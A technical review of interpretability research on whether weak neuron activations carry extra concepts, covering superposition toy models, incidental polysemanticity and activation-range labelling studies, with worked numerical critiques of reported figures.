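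In a constructed example with a bias of −0.25, interference of 0.2 becomes ReLU(0.2 − 0.25) = 0, while a true signal of 1 becomes 0.75. The bias removes the interference but also a quarter of the true signal. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks use slightly negative biases in this way and lengthen the feature directions to compensate for the lost signal. In the example, lengthening them enough to multiply every reading by 1.25 restores the true signal to 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. The interference grows to 0.25, which the bias still cancels.

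But this correction also weakens faint true signals. A feature with a true value of 0.5 now reads 0.375, and one with a value of 0.2 reads 0, just like the interference. So this network discards weak values instead of storing concepts in them. If the toy model's outputs stand for the next layer's neurons, any interference that the bias doesn't remove would appear as weak activations of those neurons. For example, with a bias of −0.25 and no lengthening, a pentagon neighbour would still have a noise reading of about 0.06.

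Mathematical guarantees for this kind of network also exclude weak values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which ReLU(WᵀWx + b) is positive for exactly the features that are present. For d neurons and n features, the results cover random inputs with up to about d/log n features present on average. But they require each feature to be 0 or 1, because recovering the set of present features would not be feasible if some had very small values. For example, the network would have to distinguish a feature present at 0.01 from interference of the same size.

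They also give an example in which a small value is ambiguous. Red, green and blue are represented by three evenly spaced directions in a plane. Dark red, with a red value of 1/3 and no green or blue, is stored as the point (1/3, 0). Salmon, with red, green and blue values of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, is stored as the same point because the green and blue cancel most of the red. A small hidden value can therefore mean one faint feature or three strong ones. If at most two of the three colours can be present, the point can only mean dark red.

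### How weak activations could carry a concept

Weak activations can still be useful, because a readout can combine many of them before it applies a threshold. The earlier example with 100 neurons showed how such a sum recovers a feature, but it left out noise. In a constructed example with noise, a feature adds 0.2 to each of 25 neurons when it is present, and each neuron has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signal in one neuron is only twice the noise, so a threshold halfway between the neuron's average activations with and without the feature would misclassify about 16% of each group of inputs.

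A later neuron that gives each of the 25 a weight of 0.2 receives a signal of 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. Independent noise partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum is √25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio rises from 2 to 10, and the error rate at the halfway threshold falls to about three in ten million. A bias of −0.25 would now do no harm, because the sum is large even though each activation is small.

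The improvement depends on the noise being independent across neurons. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the ratio would be about 5.4 instead of 10. With each neuron's ratio fixed at 2, the combined ratio could never exceed about 6.3, however many neurons were added. In a trained network, much of the noise would come from other features, and a cat that activates several of the 25 neurons would make their noise correlated.

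The neurons' ReLUs are a further obstacle. If each neuron's sum before the ReLU were −0.3 without the feature, adding 0.2 would raise it only to −0.1. All 25 outputs would stay at zero, so the next layer would have nothing to add up. The code works only if enough of these sums are already near or above zero, perhaps because the neurons' biases keep them there or because other features are present.

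### Toy models with ReLU neurons

The main toy model can't show where extra features sit within a neuron's range, because its hidden layer has no ReLU. In the two-feature case, the second feature is stored as negative values of h, which a ReLU neuron would turn into zero. Rotating h and the weights together also leaves every output of the main model unchanged. A feature stored as (1, 0) could equally well be stored as (0.31, 0.95), so it is arbitrary whether the first neuron carries it strongly or weakly.

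Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with ReLU neurons in the hidden layer. The first version kept the same task but used h = ReLU(Wx). Many neurons represented one feature each, and more neurons became polysemantic as sparsity rose. But this task doesn't need a hidden ReLU. If the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

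In a second version, the network needs the hidden ReLU because it has to output the absolute value of each feature, and the features range from −1 to 1. One feature normally takes two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues gave the network 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features without sharing. Each neuron represented a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, the network computed absolute values for more features by sharing neurons.

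At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. Elhage and colleagues conclude that such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, while its weaker activations would be "much more polysemantic". Of the toy-model results, this is the closest to the claim that weak activations carry extra concepts. They infer it from the weights and do not report sorting the activations by size, but the inference is fairly safe in a network this simple.

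They also traced how one trained network uses such neurons. In the pattern that they call asymmetric superposition, a neuron might compute

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and send ½a to the output for feature 1 and 2a to the output for feature 2. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, then a is 0.5, and the second output receives the correct value of 1. The first output receives a false 0.25. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then a is 2, and the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives a false 4. Another neuron cancels that by strongly inhibiting the second output whenever x₁ is positive. The inhibition can safely overshoot, because the output has a ReLU.

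So the second feature never drives this neuron above 0.5, a quarter of the maximum for the first, and the network recovers it with a larger output weight. This neuron alone is ambiguous, since x₁ = 0.25 also gives a = 0.5, but the inhibiting neuron resolves which feature is present. This arrangement emerged from training rather than by design, so it is better evidence than the example with 25 neurons. It also needs only two neurons.

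This example still doesn't show that extra features should go in small activations. Elhage and colleagues describe two instances of the pattern in one network, and the weights above are their illustration, not measurements. They can't use the loss to measure how much computing in superposition helps as features become rarer, because changing the sparsity changes the task. They report that penalizing the size of hidden activations removes superposition from the toy models and raises the loss. But the penalty removes both strong and weak sharing, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of using weak activations. A better comparison would be networks in which features could share a neuron only if they activated it at similar strengths.

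### How a network divides its dimensions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) explains sharing by how a network divides its capacity among features. The number of dimensions limits the total capacity, so giving more to one feature leaves less for the others. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for each shared feature. A feature gets no capacity if even its first small increase would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and a full dimension if its last small increase would still reduce the loss by more.

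They solve this exactly for a model that computes a function of its input instead of copying it. The correct output is y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network computes ‖Wx‖² + b. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

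If k is 3 or less, every feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2)/(k − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1, where λ is the value that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. For a feature that is present 10% of the time and then evenly distributed over a range centred on zero, k is 18. The network then ignores features with an importance below about 0.12λ and gives a full dimension to those above λ. A feature with an importance of 0.5λ gets about 0.43 of a dimension. If features are present only 2% of the time, k is 90 and the lower limit falls to about 0.02λ, so many more minor features are worth storing.

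Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU and GELU, two common activation functions, and found the same general pattern. This supports the idea that important features get their own dimensions and minor ones share dimensions, but it doesn't show that minor features are represented by the weak activations of neurons that mainly represent something else. With squared activations, the output depends only on the length of Wx, so rotating the hidden layer changes how strongly each neuron represents a feature without changing the loss.

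The two toy models also differ in how widely they spread interference. Elhage and colleagues often found small groups of features, such as pairs and triangles, with no interference between groups. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Superposition* that features in this model settle into such separate subspaces once they have used up all the capacity. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, and each unavoidably affects many neurons. We would therefore expect each neuron in an image network to carry small traces of many features if the network resembles the second model, while a neuron might carry only two or three features, at comparable strengths, if it resembles the first.

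Ivanov and colleagues add that overlap isn't always a way to save space. For example, the days of the week may share a subspace because their order matters. By the same reasoning, a car neuron may activate weakly for a truck because the network represents cars and trucks as similar, without the neuron carrying an extra concept.

### Storing features and computing with them

Most of these models store features and read them back, but a layer of an image classifier also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "windows above and wheels below", and this takes far more neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a network computing m′ outputs such as pairwise ANDs, where each output is 1 only if both of its input features are present, needs on the order of at least √(m′ log m′) neurons. Representing m′ features can take as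 few as about log m′ neurons. If m′ is one million, that is roughly 4,500 neurons for computing and 20 for representing, ignoring constant factors.

Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound applies to an architecture that can compute any list of outputs from a large family when given different parameters. A single fixed task can need fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of features with shared neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 if one of its features is present and 1 if two are. To read a particular AND, one averages the neurons connected to both features. Each AND is therefore spread over many neurons, as in the example with 25 neurons, but the individual activations are not weak. For simple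 inputs, the formula for the required width grows with the eighth power of a logarithm. That power is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, so the construction is little evidence about networks of practical size.

Small errors build up across successive layers of this kind, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round the values back towards zero or one. This is another reason for a deep network to remove weak values rather than use them to store information.

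Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate the best threshold for a layer that reads ANDs from a superposed code. If k features are present and the code has d dimensions, interference in one reading is about √(k/d), or 0.1 for 10 features in 1,000 dimensions. The readings of two features add up to about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many are present, so the threshold must lie between 1 and 2. With a threshold of 1.5, getting every AND right with high probability takes about 8k log m dimensions for m features, provided that log k is much smaller than log m. The best threshold reduces this to 2k log m. In that regime it approaches 2, because absent features vastly outnumber present ones and false alarms are the main risk. The layer that needs the fewest dimensions therefore ignores almost all sums below 2.

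These proofs show what networks could do, but training may not find the same solutions. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 rare features, and its loss was lower than it would have been from computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the other 50. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the training setup, which mixed other inputs into the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

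Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network on a clean version of the task. With the usual squared error, the network learned only 50 of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half. The fourth power gives large errors much more weight. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as nine errors of 1/3 when errors are squared, but nine times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. So even with rare features and too few neurons, whether training leads to shared neurons depends on the loss.

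Each feature in this network uses five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. All the other weights are slightly negative, at about −0.02, so a positive feature gives the neurons outside its group a slightly negative input, which the ReLU sets to zero. The neurons are highly polysemantic, but none has one main feature and several weaker ones. When only one positive feature is present, a weak activation usually means a small value of one of the 10 to 12 features that can also activate the neuron strongly. Negative inputs produce activations of about 0.02 in the neurons outside a feature's group, but the correct output for a negative input is 0, so using these activations would not improve the network's output.

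## Theory and toy models in which neurons are shared by chance

Features can also share a neuron by chance, even when a layer has enough neurons for all of them. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) traces this incidental polysemanticity to random starting weights, combined with some pressure during training to represent each feature with few neurons. Several of the same researchers give the derivation in a forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

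### A network with neurons to spare

The network in the post has to copy its input. It has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each training example contains exactly one feature, with a value of 1. If Wᵢ is the list of the m weights between feature i and the neurons, then the hidden layer's output when feature i is present is simply Wᵢ. The network uses the same weights to read the features back, so its output for feature j is

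ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ).

There are no biases, and the hidden neurons have no ReLU of their own.

The outputs are all correct if every Wᵢ has length 1 and no two features have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1, meets both conditions. Putting two features on one neuron with weights of 1 and −1 also meets them, because their dot product is −1 and the final ReLU turns it into 0. A third feature could not share that neuron, because its weight would have the same sign as one of the other two.

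Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations:

L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ Σₖ|Wᵢₖ|],

where Wᵢₖ is the weight between feature i and neuron k. Without the penalty, rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, and nothing would tie features to particular neurons. With it, concentrating a feature is cheaper. A feature of length 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons has 100 weights of 0.1, which add up to 10, while a feature on a single neuron has one weight of 1.

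### How one neuron wins a feature

The starting weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√m, or about 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. By chance, one of a feature's weights is the largest. If we ignore the other features for now, and drop a constant factor of 4 as the post does, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ.

The first term makes large weights grow faster than small ones, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. A weight therefore grows if its size is above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) and shrinks if it is below.

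This threshold moves during training. The length of Wᵢ soon settles near the point where growth and shrinkage balance, and the threshold is then about

θ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ² / Σₖ|Wᵢₖ|.

This threshold is an average of the weights' sizes, with larger weights counting for more, so some weights lie above it and some below unless all are the same size. If a feature has two weights left, 0.8 and 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71. The larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks until only the larger remains. The researchers call this a winner-take-all dynamic. Ignoring constant factors, the number of nonzero weights falls as 1/(λt)², where t is the training time, and reaches one at about t = 1/λ.

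### How two features come to share a winner

Other features have little influence at first, because random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles and their dot products start small. Training then quickly shrinks the positive ones.

That changes when two features depend on the same neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other. Gradient descent then shrinks both weights until at least one soon drops to zero, and that feature comes to rely on a different neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the false readings are negative and the ReLU removes them, so nothing pushes the features onto separate neurons and both weights can grow to full size.

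One can estimate how often this happens in the same way as one counts shared birthdays. Every neuron is equally likely to have a feature's largest starting weight, so any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out with the same favourite. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, which gives an expected

n(n − 1)/(2m)

colliding pairs. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is 4,950/1,000, or about five. In roughly half of these pairs the weights have opposite signs, so two or three neurons should end up with two features each. For large n, the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m).

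The researchers trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, the number of shared neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the total number of neurons. The factor of 1/4 also seemed fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 shared neurons out of 256 in the narrowest network and 4 out of 4,096 in the widest. It assumes that the largest starting weight always wins. That is the most likely outcome, but a collision with another feature can eliminate that weight, and the researchers have not worked out how often this happens.

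When features share neurons by chance, doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of shared ones. With 256 features, the expected number of shared neurons stays above one until the network has about 16,000 neurons. If features shared neurons only for lack of space, sharing could stop as soon as the network had 256 neurons.

### Noise in the hidden layer

Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity. Like the L1 penalty, some noise distributions favour putting each feature on a single neuron, after which two features may share one by chance. But independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance in every neuron does not favour this, because its distribution stays the same under any rotation of the layer.

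Noise with thinner tails than a normal distribution can favor putting a feature on a single neuron. In a constructed example, each neuron's noise is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and an absent feature has a reading of −0.1 before the noise and the final ReLU. If the feature is on a single neuron with a weight of 1, the noise moves the reading to 0 or −0.2, and the output is correct either way. If the feature is spread over many neurons, the noise in its reading has the same standard deviation but is nearly normal, so the reading rises above zero and the output is wrong about 16% of the time.

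Noise that is usually zero but occasionally large instead favours spreading the feature across neurons. If the noise is zero 90% of the time and otherwise 0.32 or −0.32, its standard deviation is again 0.1, but the expected squared error is about three times as large with the feature on a single neuron as with the feature spread out. The effect reverses at a kurtosis of roughly 3, that of a normal distribution. In this example, the noise that favours single neurons has a kurtosis of 1, and the noise that favours spreading has one of 10.

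Dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons, also favours spreading features over many neurons. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this redundancy as one possible origin of polysemantic neurons. Suppose training switches off each neuron half the time and doubles the output of the rest. A feature on one neuron is then read as 0 or 2 when the correct value is 1. If the feature is spread over 25 neurons with weights of 0.2, the reading still averages 1, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.2.

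This mechanism fits concepts in the weak range better than the others in this section. Each of the 25 neurons would respond only weakly to the feature, and the feature could be spread this way in a layer with neurons to spare. The sharing wouldn't be an accident, though, because spreading the feature lowers the loss during training. Networks normally run without dropout after training, so the finished network might work just as well with the feature on one neuron.

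### What chance sharing predicts for weak activations

If training runs to completion, the losing weights in the L1 model go to zero and the winning ones approach 1 or −1, leaving almost nothing in between. One of the researchers confirmed in the forum discussion that all the weights in the counting experiment ended up at 0 or close to 1 or −1. A neuron that wins two features therefore represents both strongly, so this mechanism explains shared strong responses much better than it explains a second concept that appears only in weak ones.

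Even the strong responses don't carry over directly to an image network, where the neurons' own ReLUs would erase the feature with the negative weight. The InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars responds positively to both, and training in this model breaks up that kind of collision. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that features could also share a neuron harmlessly if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. The neuron for cats and cars seems closer to this case.

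Chance could still leave concepts in the weak range if training stops early. By the formula above, a feature still has about 25 weights of about 0.2 at t = 0.2/λ. All the features in the post are equally common, so they would reach this stage together, and no neuron would have a strong main feature. If the features differed in frequency, the rare ones would lag behind, because both the growth and the penalty act on a feature's weights only when that feature is present. A feature ten times rarer would need about ten times as long. A neuron could then respond at full strength to a common feature and weakly to several rare ones. This would look much like the primary and secondary features that Elhage and colleagues found in networks with too few neurons. The post doesn't test this case, so it is only an extrapolation from the equations.

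The researchers acknowledge that without the L1 penalty, every neuron would keep a nonzero weight for every feature. The resulting weak responses would mean little, because rotating the hidden layer would not change the loss. L1 penalties are uncommon in practice. The researchers suggest that activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, might create a similar winner-take-all dynamic, but they did not study either.

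### When features appear together

The most serious objection in the forum discussion is that every training example contains exactly one feature, so two features on the same neuron never interfere with each other. One commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that the result depends on this assumption. They still considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but said it would be good to test.

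The commenter is right that sharing would then increase the error. If each feature were present independently with probability p, sharing would add 2p² to the expected squared error, as in the earlier example with two features in one dimension. Sharing could still be worthwhile in that example because the alternative was to drop a feature, but here moving one feature to an unused neuron would remove the added error.

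But gradient descent may not find that solution. Suppose one of the two features acquires a small weight ε on an unused neuron. This lowers the expected squared error by about 2p²ε², but it raises the L1 penalty by about pλε. The loss therefore rises at first, and it falls below its starting value only once ε exceeds about λ/(2p). For p = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, this threshold is 0.05, so a much smaller weight would shrink back to zero. For the same p and λ = 0.00001, the threshold is only 0.0005, and the randomness of training might be enough to push ε past it. So the commenter's prediction is most plausible when p is much larger than λ. When features are rare and the penalty is strong, a network could get stuck with shared neurons that make its performance slightly worse.

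### How much sharing in trained networks is incidental

It is unclear how much of this happens in real image classifiers. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental, and whether one could tell from the finished network alone. The n²/(4m) formula is hard to apply because nobody knows how many features an image network represents.

The post proposes a way to separate two features that share a neuron. One would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, add a little noise to the incoming weights, and train for a few more steps. Ideally, each copy would take over one of the features. Success wouldn't by itself show that the sharing was incidental, because an extra neuron would also help a layer that had too few. The change in the loss would be more informative, because separating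 the features should barely affect the loss if the sharing was incidental and harmless, but should lower it if the layer had too few neurons. A large drop could also mean that training had got stuck in a poor arrangement, so one would still need to compare the result with networks trained from other random starting weights.

Shi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that the relative contributions of rotation, training noise and superposition to polysemanticity in a trained model "have not been measured". Superposition is the usual working hypothesis, though the evidence for it comes mainly from toy models. There is some evidence from language models that chance isn't the whole explanation. *Signal in the Noise* found that two separately trained models shared patterns of interference between unrelated features, which random starting weights alone would not predict.

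## Labelling what neurons respond to at each level of activation

Most automatic labelling methods describe only a neuron's strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the approach to a neuron's whole activation range. Their study provides the most direct evidence on what image neurons respond to when they are weakly active, but that evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest, partly because the matching score favours large, common concepts such as colours.

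### Labels for the top 0.5%

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the standard method. They assembled Broden, a set of pictures with labels for over 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they enlarge the activation map to the size of the picture, keep the top 0.5% of positions and score every concept by its intersection over union:

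IoU = (positions in both regions)/(positions in at least one of them),

where one region is the neuron's and the other is the concept's. The best-scoring concept becomes the label, and the neuron counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04. That is a low bar. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a critique from 2023, objects that even the best example neurons reach only about 0.3.

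But the labels do depend on the network's own neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, making each new unit a mixture of the 256 original neurons. This reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, even though a network can undo such a rotation and classify exactly as before. So the strongest activations of these image neurons differ from those of random directions, unlike those of the BERT neurons described earlier.

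A single word can also mislabel a neuron that responds to something broader. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, therefore searched for logical formulas that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. One neuron's single-word label was "bullring". Its longer formula included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the neuron seems to detect most kinds of sports field. Allowing ten concepts instead of one raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099.

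Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand, considering both the words in each label and the pictures, and judged 31% of them polysemantic. For 28 of the 128, the words seemed unrelated but the pictures had something in common. For example, the neuron labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. Judged by the words alone, about 53% of the neurons would have counted as polysemantic.

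### Labels across the whole range

La Rosa and colleagues applied the same kind of search to five ranges of each neuron's activations. To set the ranges, they grouped the neuron's non-zero activations into clusters with k-means, which assigns each value to the cluster with the nearest average. The boundaries therefore differ from neuron to neuron. Cluster 1 holds the lowest values and cluster 5 the highest, including the top 0.5%. Each cluster gets its own formula of three concepts. The researchers also tried ten and fifteen clusters, but fewer than 30% of the labels were new.

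La Rosa and colleagues ran their main experiments on the same layer of ResNet18 as Mu and Andreas, with concepts from Ade20k, a dataset of labelled scenes. The clusters of lowest activations often got labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across neurons. In untrained networks, every cluster got labels of this kind. La Rosa and colleagues call them default labels because the search converges to them when activations are random. The table gives the share of 128 randomly chosen neurons whose whole formula was a default label.

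| Network | Cluster 1 (lowest) | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, after a ReLU | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DenseNet161, without a ReLU | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |

The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU, so its values can be negative, and those near zero fall in the middle cluster. Default labels are thus most common near zero in both networks. A few other formulas mix a default part with a specific concept. La Rosa and colleagues suspect these come from imperfect boundaries between the clusters.

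The second cluster in ResNet18 is the best evidence here for concepts in fairly weak activations, because about 60% of neurons had a formula with no default part in that cluster. But a specific label doesn't necessarily indicate a second concept. It may describe the same thing that activates the neuron strongly, or something that often appears beside it.

DenseNet161's most negative values nearly always got specific labels too. After a ReLU, later layers could not have used these concepts.

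### Why a default label doesn't prove noise

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that neurons with default labels either recognise nothing specific in that range or ignore the concepts there. But the IoU makes default labels likely even if the range contains a specific concept.

Suppose that a cluster covers a share a of all positions, a label covers a share s, and the two are unrelated. Their expected IoU is then about

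as/(a + s − as),

which rises with s. The label that covers the most picture area therefore wins, and a union of common colours covers a lot. In ResNet18, the labels of the lowest cluster covered 54% of that cluster's positions on average, and the cluster covered 34% of the labels' positions. If there was no relation between them, the labels covered about 54% of all positions and the cluster about 34%. The formula then gives an IoU of about 0.26, close to the reported average of 0.27.

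Now suppose that cars cover 2% of all positions and that all of those positions fall in the lowest cluster. This would be a strong association, because only 34% of them would fall there by chance. But the IoU for "car" would be just 0.02/0.34 ≈ 0.06, far lower than for the colours. Even a concept that lay entirely within the cluster would have to cover at least 9% of all positions to reach 0.26, and few objects are that common.

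The 93% figure shows that no very common concept matches the lowest activations better than the default colours do, but it can't rule out rarer concepts. A fairer test would compare the number of a concept's positions that fall in the cluster with the number expected by chance, and repeat the comparison for random directions in the same layer.

Another of the study's measures has a similar problem. La Rosa and colleagues hid everything in each picture except the labelled region, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the neuron's activations in the given range matched the originals. The similarity averaged 0.64 for the lowest cluster and 0.58 for the highest. A higher score should indicate a closer link between label and activations, yet the default labels in the lowest cluster scored slightly higher than the specific ones in the highest, possibly because default labels leave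 more of the picture visible.

### From general scenes to particular objects

In layers with a ReLU, the labels often become more specific as the activation rises, from general ones such as "building" or "sky" in the lower clusters to particular objects in the higher ones. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation. For example, the labels of neuron 455 describe streets in increasingly specific settings. This looks like the graded answer, in which weak activations represent the same concept as strong ones, but to a lesser degree.

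Part of this pattern could come from the scoring. A region that covers 10% of all positions can have an IoU of at most 0.1 with a concept that covers 1%, but up to 1 with a concept that covers 10%. If the lower clusters cover more positions, they will tend to be labelled with concepts that also cover more positions, such as "sky" rather than "lamp".

La Rosa and colleagues labelled 100 neurons using cutoffs from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, and found that the labels shifted from objects towards colours as the range widened. They argue that size can't be the reason, because colours and objects have similar average areas. But the IoU adds up positions over the whole dataset, so it also depends on how often a concept appears. In Broden, the source of their labels, the average colour appears in 59,250 pictures and the average object in 491.

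Their other argument is better. They also labelled ranges of the same size from the bottom of the activations, and these got a different mix of labels from the ranges at the top, which size alone can't explain. The difference shows that strong and weak activations relate differently to the labelled concepts, but this could be because the weak ones are noisier.

La Rosa and colleagues also report that low activations capture the surroundings of the objects that high activations detect. Some of this is probably an artefact of enlarging the activation map. At the usual input size, the last layer of ResNet18 produces a map of only 7 by 7 values. La Rosa and colleagues follow the set-up of Mu and Andreas, who enlarge the map by blending neighbouring values. If one value is 10 and its neighbour is 0, the pixels between them get values such as 7.5, 5 and 2.5. The neuron never produced these values,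 but the analysis would put some of them in the lower clusters and match them with whatever lies next to the object.

A neuron could also plausibly produce real weak activations at an object's edge. Each position in such a late layer responds to a large part of the picture, so a position over the sky may respond weakly to the tower beneath it. "Sky" would then be a poor label, because the neuron would be responding to the tower. To separate these cases, one could label only the values the neuron actually produces, then remove the tower from the picture and check whether the activation over the sky persists.

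### The rise to 85% polysemantic neurons

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels of all five clusters were related. By this standard, about 85% were polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found in the top range. One polysemantic neuron, number 368, had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

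It would be easy to conclude that weak activations contain many extra concepts. But a neuron also has more chances to fail when there are five labels to check. Suppose that each cluster independently had a 31% chance of getting a label with unrelated concepts. The share of neurons with at least one such label would be

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%,

even if the weak clusters were no more mixed than the strongest one. This is only a rough comparison. The clusters of one neuron aren't independent, and La Rosa and colleagues used formulas of three concepts, not ten. They also compared labels between clusters, which gives a neuron further ways to fail. Still, the rise from 31% to 85% is about what one might expect from looking five times.

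The default labels complicate the count further. In the lowest cluster, 93% of neurons have a default label, so at least 93% would be polysemantic if the judges always counted default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey" as unrelated to a neuron's other labels. The reported figure is lower, so the judges must have ignored or accepted some of these labels. If the two percentages describe the same neurons, at least 8% of them, or about ten, were judged not polysemantic despite having a default label. The judges may still have counted default labels against other neurons. For example, some default labels include "sky", which might seem related to a street but not to a closet.

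The surroundings of an object could also raise the count. A boat neuron whose weak activations got the label "sky" might seem to respond to unrelated things, even if those activations came only from the edges of boats. Unrelated words can also describe pictures with a common pattern, as with the neuron for vertical rails. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgement subjective and say the percentages are only an indication. The 85% figure is best treated as the rough share of neurons with at least one odd label, not as an estimate of how many have a second concept in their weak range.

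### Looking at whole pictures

*CLIP-Dissect* avoids the problems with regions by sampling whole pictures when it compares wider ranges of activation. The descriptions of neurons in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fitted the top 0.1% of pictures much better than the top 1% or 5%. Colours and other simple concepts stayed more consistent than objects and scenes, perhaps because colours are common enough to fill the top 5%. The researchers compared the pictures by eye and gave no numbers, so the result doesn't show whether the poorly fitting pictures form groups of their own.

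*CLIP-Dissect* reports labelling accuracy for the final layer, where each neuron stands for one known category. For ResNet-50, its preferred scoring rule labelled 95% of these neurons correctly using only the 100 pictures that activated each one most. A rule that used the top 5% of pictures labelled 89.8% correctly. Plain cosine similarity over all the pictures labelled only 15.9% correctly, probably because it gives too much weight to pictures that don't activate the neuron strongly, the researchers think.

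So for a final-layer neuron, one can still find the right label when including much of the weaker range, but not when including all of it. The scoring rules also differ in other ways, so weak activations may not explain the whole gap. Hidden neurons may behave differently, because training doesn't assign each of them a single category.

Another way to study the full range is to label pictures by hand at every level of activation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata et al., 2021) does this for some neurons in CLIP's image network, including one for Donald Trump, one for mental health and several for regions of the world. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 pictures to chart how likely each kind of picture is at a given activation. This probability is the right quantity for deciding what a weak activation means, as the base-rate example with snow showed.

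Cammarata found that neurons sometimes have a "regime change" between medium and strong activations. An abrupt change is evidence against the graded answer, because it suggests that something else activates the neuron at medium levels. This could still be related to the main concept, as a politician's supporters are to the politician. Negative values before the ReLU were often interpretable too, much as in DenseNet161. But the work doesn't show how common regime changes are, because its sample is small compared with other studies of several neurons and the researchers chose neurons with striking themes.

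### Activation bands in language models

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests the idea of separate ranges on many more neurons, though in language models. Haider and colleagues recorded each neuron's activations on texts from labelled categories, such as four kinds of news. Within a category, a neuron's activations were close to normally distributed. The abstract calls the overlap between categories "minimal", but the detailed results vary widely.

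The clearest separation was in BERT on a set of 14 article topics, where two categories overlapped by less than a quarter in 86% of comparisons. The figure was 67% in GPT-2 and 27% in Llama-3.2-3B, a larger and newer model. On a set of emotions, the overlap in Llama was less than a quarter in only 4% of comparisons and more than three quarters in 42%.

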